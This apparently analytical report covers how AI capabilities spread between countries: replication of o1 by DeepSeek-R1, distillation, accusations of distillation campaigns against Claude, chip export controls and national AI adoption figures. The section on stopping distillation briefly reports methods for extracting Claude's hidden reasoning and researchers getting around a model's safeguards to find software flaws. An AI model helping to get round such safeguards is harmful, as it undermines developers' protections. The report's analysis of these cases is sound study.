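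RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. On a measure of how well predicted protein shapes fit the real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%.

The team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, which a university could afford. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about half its estimate for AlphaFold 2. That figure matches the V100's ordinary 16-bit speed. If the team used the chip's faster tensor cores at the same utilization, the total would be about 5.8 × 10²¹, nearly twice the AlphaFold 2 estimate.

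Baker's group had also worked on protein structure for more than two decades, so it could do more with an outline than most laboratories. The case is good evidence that experts can rebuild a breakthrough from hints when the experiments are cheap, but frontier language models cost far more to train.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to teach the model to reason at length before answering. It also showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It published a few examples of the reasoning but hid the full text from users. Other developers knew the approach worked but did not know what OpenAI had rewarded, which algorithm it had used or what problems the model had trained on.

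DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and explained its method in a paper. It started with V3, a conventional language model that it had finished the month before, and gave it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and a simple program marked them. The training algorithm, which DeepSeek had published in 2024, then gave each answer the value

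advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the four correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Older methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be, but comparing answers within a group removes the need for it.

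This training alone raised the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 16% to 71%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed this by first training V3 on a few thousand readable examples and adding further rounds of training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as o1. DeepSeek also spared later developers some experiments by reporting that scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps had not worked well.

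R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Most of R1's total went into training V3, the model it was built on. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to train V3. Neither chip-hour figure includes preliminary experiments. DeepSeek could follow o1 within months because it already had a strong model to build on. A developer without one would have had to train it first.

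Others may have been faster still. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. It compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. The Soviet bomb project had the same advantage of knowing what would work.

### Researchers who change jobs

A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a rival brings tacit knowledge and remembers which ideas failed, but cannot legally take OpenAI's code.

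China trains more leading AI researchers than the United States does. Of the researchers who wrote the top fifth of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. But 42% worked in the United States and only 28% in China. By 2026, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. The two sources may define "top" differently, so the shift towards China may be smaller than it looks. The Council also says that researchers based in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 if the past decade's trend persists. That would be a very fast change from the present ratio, which is below 1.2.

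A country may also need fewer returning emigrants than Slater's story suggests. In 2025, Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. They found that more than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

Higher pay still draws people towards the leading developers. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks this gap helps explain why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people leave rich laboratories for poorer ones, such as the French developer Mistral, but others move the opposite way. Informal talk between researchers probably benefits companies clustered around San Francisco most, much as patent citations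 tend to come from near the original inventor.

### Teaching a small model with a large one

Distillation originally meant training a smaller model on the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the larger model's finished text, but training on that text also works.

DeepSeek demonstrated this by using R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and training several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on them. The examples contained about 4 billion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), or about 0.02% of the 18 trillion that Qwen2.5 had already learned from. The table shows how the models scored on AIME, on a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

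| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored close to its teacher, R1, even though R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, only some of which it uses for each token. The smallest student scored 44 points lower than the largest on AIME, but only 10 points lower on the easier mathematics test. Reporting only the easier test would make distillation look much more powerful than it is.

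DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. That model scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from R1, so training the small model on a stronger model's reasoning worked better than reinforcement learning.

It is less clear how much compute distillation saves across a broad range of abilities. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold, but the evidence is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed similar models after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Distilled models may also do well on benchmarks but poorly elsewhere, particularly when they have to recall facts. A model also usually needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, so the follower still has to build and pay for that training.

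### Accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, who replaced accounts as they lost them.

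According to Anthropic, the developers mainly wanted examples of programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers, which supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes much larger campaigns. The table gives the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each developer.

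| Developer | Disclosed in February | Disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million from May to July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

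*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators Alibaba had nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

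Anthropic alleged that, beyond distillation, Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models and to research new architectures. Such help could improve Alibaba's ability to absorb and use outside knowledge even if it never trained a model on Claude's answers.

Distillation seems to have mattered more to some developers than to others. The February disclosure lists 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax's exchanges could have held 100 billion tokens, which would be 25 times as much text as DeepSeek's examples.

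The US government goes further. In a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". But the advisory lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the sources for R1 and V3, and all three came out after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list also omits o1, the model that R1 matched.

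### Denials and a 15-day record

None of the three companies had responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI, though web pages used to train V3 might have contained text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to the legal and policy site Just Security.

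The fiercest dispute was over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to a new architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2. Dean Ball of OpenAI criticized K3's release but conceded that distillation could not explain its performance (李, 2026). Other researchers said the accusation lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

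A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have set a Guinness record by distilling and training a frontier model in 15 days, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. He was counting from 1 July, but Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before K3. That is too little time to develop such a model from scratch, but enough to add Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training. The joke is therefore a good reply to the claim that K3 is merely a copy of Fable 5, but not to the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable 5's outputs. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

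China's government rejected the accusations against K3 as baseless and argued that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. After the agencies' advisory in September, the government called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

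Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic keeps private most of the network addresses, account data and other records it uses to attribute the campaigns, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Its figures are detailed enough to make extensive collection likely, but they do not show how much that collection improved the Chinese models.

### Attempts to stop distillation

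In February, Anthropic described software that looks for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of near-identical prompts from coordinated accounts. It also tightened identity checks for the educational, research and start-up accounts that resellers often abused, and began sharing signs of distillation with other developers.

Anthropic's later measures made Claude's outputs less useful to other developers. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Developers then looked for ways to recover the full text. One tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Others saved a coded reference to the hidden reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session. Editing earlier parts of a conversation could also make the model reveal its reasoning, so with Fable 5.1 Anthropic stopped new accounts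 from doing this.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the stolen data less useful. But a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers.

Campaigns grew much larger after the first countermeasures, though better detection may account for part of the increase. Still, according to Anthropic, Z.ai's staff gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable 5 because of its safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One developer's defences may therefore achieve little unless its rivals have equally good ones. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Withholding a model is the surest defence, but the developer loses most of the customers who would pay for it.

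### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could compensate: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods and distilling its models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Invention probably does not favour laboratories that are behind. Scarcity may push a poor laboratory to find efficient methods, but testing them takes compute, and some innovations save more in large training runs than in small ones. Copying methods helps followers somewhat, but leaders also learn from followers. Distillation clearly favours followers, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it.

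This may seem hard to reconcile with followers being only months behind. But when the frontier moves fast, even a tenfold disadvantage in compute need not mean a long lag. Let *R* be the factor by which the leader's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows each year. If the follower knows all the same methods, has *G* times less compute and saves a factor of *s* through distillation, then

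lag in years = log(*G*/*s*) / log *R*.

The table gives the lag for a tenfold compute gap. The growth rates are illustrative.

| Compute saved by distillation | Lag if *R* = 5 | Lag if *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 12 months |
| Twofold | 12 months | 8 months |
| Threefold | 9 months | 6 months |
| Fivefold | 5 months | 4 months |

The average Chinese lag of seven months and CAISI's estimate of eight both fall within this range, so Epoch AI's pessimism about closing the gap is compatible with a short lag. A constant ratio of compute also implies a constant lag, which may explain why the leaders have not pulled away. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert finds it surprising that they haven't, given how much more they spend.

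In this calculation, if distillation had cut the compute needed to a third, ending it would add six to eight months to the lag. Lambert expects a smaller effect, writing that distillation is "not a panacea" and that regulating it will not determine the balance of capabilities. The two views differ mainly over how much compute distillation saves, which nobody has measured well for a frontier model.

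### Knowing a method and paying for it

The calculation favors the follower because it assumes that methods spread instantly and work right away. In practice, a developer must find out which version of a method works with its own data, chips and model. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so published methods and leaks have not spared them most of the research.

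A developer that knew a rival's method perfectly would still have to train a new model. If that takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes, the developer could not catch up in less time.

RoseTTAFold's team needed 64 chips for four weeks, and DeepSeek could build R1 cheaply because it had already paid for the base model, V3. A follower with good engineers but without a strong base model or enough chips might understand the next breakthrough within weeks and still be unable to reproduce it. It would also have fewer chips to run AI systems that do research. Epoch AI expects this disadvantage to matter more within a few years, and it could widen the gap in capability even if the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stayed the same.

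## What happened when chips and models were withheld

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and in June 2026 it cut off foreign access to two American AI models. Such restrictions resemble natural experiments, in which researchers compare what happened before and after an outside event changed one condition, but other conditions changed too. For example, ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first chip controls and started a worldwide rush for the same chips.

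### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, whose slower links between chips kept it within the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The bureau tried to close such loopholes with rules that took effect in November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor.

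American policy then became less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that July (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). China's government then discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security risks, so American policy was not the only cause of weak sales after July.

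The H200, a much stronger chip, had a similar history. The bureau's default was to refuse licences to sell it to China until January, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company would no longer ship licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). China never received many H200s, so the January change is not evidence of how a large supply would have affected its developers.

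### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. That May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, which left Chinese companies' operations abroad a way to obtain chips. Nobody knows how many they obtained over the following year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to seek licences for companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate, but let data centres keep using the chips they had.

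A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would take about five months to supply the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek used to train V3.

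The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres that already rent significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so it is too early to measure the effect.

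Smuggling is harder to measure. Johnson cites reports that deals for Nvidia chips involving the company Megaspeed totalled $12 billion, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. By comparison, one of China's largest AI data centres cost about $6.4 billion.

### How much compute China has

That data centre belongs to Huawei and is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. This measure ignores memory and the links between chips, which also affect how well the chips train models.

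In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger's computing equipment uses 170 megawatts, or 18% of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI had estimated for Colossus 2 in September. Colossus 2 therefore gets around two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. China has plenty of electricity and could accept less efficient chips if it had enough of them. But Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of the roughly 1.2 million that the November estimate implies Colossus 2 has now.

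Huawei's main difficulty in 2026 is obtaining high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which suggests that Nvidia's chip output is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch AI expects growing Chinese production to cut Nvidia's lead in memory to 11 times, while better Nvidia chips raise its lead in computing per gigabyte to nine times. Huawei would then have about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it also smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would reach only about 11%.

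These ratios compare new production, so they exaggerate the difference in how much compute the two countries have. China still has the foreign chips it bought before each restriction, and any it has smuggled or rented since.

Chinese developers have begun to use domestic chips, mostly to run finished models. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training is harder, because thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks, and one fault can interrupt them all. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years. The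 delivery company Meituan may already be an exception. It claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

### American models that foreigners could not use

Governments and the companies that make AI models can also withhold the models themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The first list for this programme, Project Glasswing, had no companies or governments from outside the United States, according to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model that month, but as an evaluator. When Anthropic wanted to expand access, the US government objected, citing security and a shortage of compute.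 On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over fifteen countries, according to a copy of its home page that Robelk posted in *Fable 5 is gone from model lists*.

A week later Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

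| Model | Who could use it | How long foreign users went without |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected US organisations from April | About two months |
| Fable 5 | No customers from 12 June to 1 July | 18 full days |
| Mythos 5 | No customers from 12 June, then some US organisations after 26 June | At least 18 full days |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. If so, the order did not keep this ability from China, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing this. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision (Bove, *Anthropic's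 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). His department reserved the right to impose licensing again (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

The episode shows how quickly a country can lose access to a foreign model, but it is weak evidence of the economic damage. Foreign users could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models, and Americans were without Fable 5 for just as long. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus thought the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. If they left, they would take their tacit knowledge with them, so restricting models could speed up the spread of research know-how.

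Mythos Preview is a better example of a national head start, because American organisations had it while nearly all others did not. The US government may regularly get such a head start, since Leicht writes that an executive order gives it exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

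Leicht warns that the effects of a permanent two-month delay could quickly compound. The output-gap formula implies that a two-month lag gives the leader 12% more output if economies double every year, and four times as much if they double every month. That gap compounds only if growth accelerates or the lag lengthens. Leicht's argument is stronger for hacking and financial trading, where AI systems compete directly and last month's model may lose to a newer one. American organisations reportedly used their two months with Mythos Preview mainly to defend themselves against cyberattacks.

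### Why a chip shortage hurts twice

Developers need chips for the experiments and training runs that improve their models. Companies then need chips to run the finished models, because each AI worker (a copy of a model that does a person's job) uses computing time for as long as it works. A country that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of developing one, but still needs chips to run it. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, quotes the researcher Lennart Heim's view that "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time".

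A country with few chips has to choose between these uses. Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower and spends half of it on research. The table shows the results of different splits of the follower's compute, using the earlier formula for the lag between models. It assumes that the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, that distillation brings no savings, and that every AI worker needs the same amount of compute.

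| Follower's compute spent on research | Lag between models | Leader's AI workers for each one in the follower country |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 months | 6 |
| 50% | 12 months | 10 |
| 80% | 10 months | 25 |
| 95% | 9 months | 100 |

If the follower raises the share of its compute spent on research from 50% to 95%, it shortens its lag by about three months but can run only a tenth as many AI workers. The lag depends on the logarithm of research compute, while the number of workers is proportional to the compute left over. A country short of chips may therefore produce more by running many copies of an older model, unless the newest models can do valuable work that older ones cannot. The choice becomes harder if AI workers also do the research, because having fewer of them then slows model improvement too.

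### Do chip controls preserve a lead or build a rival?

Supporters of the controls point to how far behind Huawei is. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei could increase its production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's. The Council also estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so these chips would have provided 37 times Horinger's computing power.

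Critics argue that the controls guarantee customers for Chinese chips that might otherwise sell badly, much as Britain's machinery bans drove skilled machine-makers to build abroad. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train new ones, and suggests that AI development could eventually centre on China. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that domestic chips had largely overcome the controls, according to Geopolitechs. But Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, according to Epoch AI. Both companies have an interest in the question, since Huawei sells chips and Z.ai needs them.

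Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls reduce China's compute for as long as they block more foreign chips than the extra chips they lead China to make. By the Council's figures, that could last until about 2028, if China would otherwise have bought millions of H200s. If transformative AI arrives by then, the controls will have held China back when it mattered most, but if it arrives much later, China may have a large chip industry that the United States cannot cut off.

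The critics also argue that lost sales in China leave American chip companies with less money for research. There is little sign of this yet. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% in a year. Its forecast for the next quarter is higher still and assumes no data centre revenue from China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

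China's effort to supply itself began before the controls. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 chip in 2019, and the government began a national programme to expand computing capacity in 2022, months before the first American rule. To show that the controls sped up the effort, analysts would need to compare Huawei's investment and output with its plans from before October 2022.

Chinese companies' orders would also help explain why H200 sales were low in 2026. The companies may have turned down chips they could have bought, which would mean that China was already committed to domestic chips and lifting the controls would change little. Or they may have placed large orders that American officials delayed, which would mean that the controls were still holding them back. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to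 approve sales faster, which suggests that at least some buyers were waiting for licences.

The lag between Chinese and American models is a poor test of the controls' effect. If controls halved China's research compute, the lag would grow by four to five months by the formula, assuming that the leader's effective compute grows five- to tenfold a year. That is less than the six-month difference between the low and high estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, which are two and eight months. The number of AI workers that China could run would halve immediately, so a shortage should appear sooner in higher prices and limits on use.

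The November 2026 rule offers a better comparison, because some Chinese developers rent far more foreign compute than others. If the developers that rent the most fall behind Chinese rivals that own their chips, the controls are working as their supporters expect. If they move their training to Ascend chips with little loss of quality or speed, the critics will have a much stronger case.

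## How far AI has entered work and production in different countries

A country with few chips can still use AI widely, because its people can use foreign chatbots. How much this changes its economy depends on what they use them for. Usage records show roughly how many people in each country use AI, and surveys of firms show how many businesses do. Data on software, robots and productivity measure production more directly, and so far they show much less change.

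### How Microsoft estimates the number of AI users

Microsoft's ranking, in which the United States is only 21st, starts from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to the company. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft turns this into national figures. For each country,

share using AI = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer) × (adjustment for phones).

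For the first factor, Microsoft counts visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Some users, especially in parts of Europe, refuse to send telemetry. If the share of a country's users who send it is below the world average, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the worldwide one. If the share is half the average, the two figures get equal weight. This blending makes unusual countries look more typical than they are.

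The adjustment for phones relies on stronger assumptions. Suppose 10% of working-age people use AI on a computer, and phones carry one and a half times as much of the country's web traffic as computers do. Microsoft assumes AI use follows the same ratio, so it estimates that 15% use AI on a phone. It also assumes that the two groups overlap only by chance, so 1.5% do both and 23.5% use AI in total. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the total would be 15%. Misra and colleagues accept that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume.

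Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little. In the first quarter of 2026, only 0.3 percentage points separated the United States in 21st place from Poland in 24th. Changes over time are more reliable because many of the errors stay the same from one quarter to the next.

### The gap between North and South

Microsoft also compares the Global North (the rich industrial countries) with the Global South. The table shows the share of working-age people who use generative AI. The first three rows are from Microsoft and the last from a report by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026).

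| Period | World | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

AI use grew by about a quarter in both the North and the South, so the ratio between them hardly changed, but the gap grew by almost three percentage points. Microsoft describes this as a widening divide.

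Use in the South will reach the North's present level in a little under three years if it keeps growing by 24% a year, or in about four years if it keeps rising by three percentage points a year. Both of these rough estimates of the lag are several times longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average.

Internet access seems to explain much of the gap. Microsoft estimates that 90% of people in the North and 66% in the South have internet access. If the South had the North's level of access and the proportion of its internet users who use AI stayed the same, its share of AI users in the first quarter of 2026 would have been 21% instead of 15%, closing almost half of the gap. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists unreliable electricity, missing data, weak management and a shortage of skills as obstacles.

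Misra and colleagues go further and argue that people in poor countries are at least as keen on AI once they are online. In the 15 countries with the least internet access, they estimate that 23% of internet users use AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. In Pakistan the figure is 33%. But their method never sets a country's computer-access factor below 0.1, however few computers it has, which may inflate the estimates for the poorest countries. Some results are hard to believe. For Burundi, where Microsoft has too little data and substitutes an East African average, the estimate is 55% of internet users, a higher share than in Norway.

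### How South Korea overtook the United States

In the first half of 2025, 25.9% of working-age people in South Korea used AI, just below the 26.3% in the United States. A year later, the share was 40.6% in South Korea and 33.0% in the United States, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

Microsoft attributes much of the rise in AI use to models getting better at local languages. ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than earlier models. Models also improved in Japanese. On one general knowledge test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English, while GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder version. The share of Japanese people using AI rose from 17% to 25% in a year, but new government policies took effect during the same period, so better models may not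 explain the whole increase.

The two countries benefited from research that OpenAI, an American company, had done and paid for. They did not have to learn how to build GPT-5, but they had to wait for OpenAI to improve its models in their languages.

It is less clear why the United States ranks so low. Its use of AI is below what Misra and colleagues would expect from its income. They suggest that public attitudes, education, regulation or the way workplaces have adopted AI may explain the gap, but they do not test any of these explanations.

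### Do richer countries use more AI?

Anthropic publishes an index of how much each country uses Claude. The index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 2% of the use and 1% of the working-age population scores 2. High-income countries average 2.02, about four times the level in middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*. Israel and Singapore are among the highest scorers.

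Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person typically uses Claude 0.7% more. This implies that a country twice as rich uses it about 1.6 times as much, and one ten times as rich about five times as much.

Strauss (2026) objects in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* that fitting one line to all countries hides differences between them. He divided the 114 countries into three equal groups by income and fitted a separate line to each. A 1% higher income was associated with 0.76% more AI use among the poorest countries, 0.44% more in the middle group and 0.63% more among the richest.

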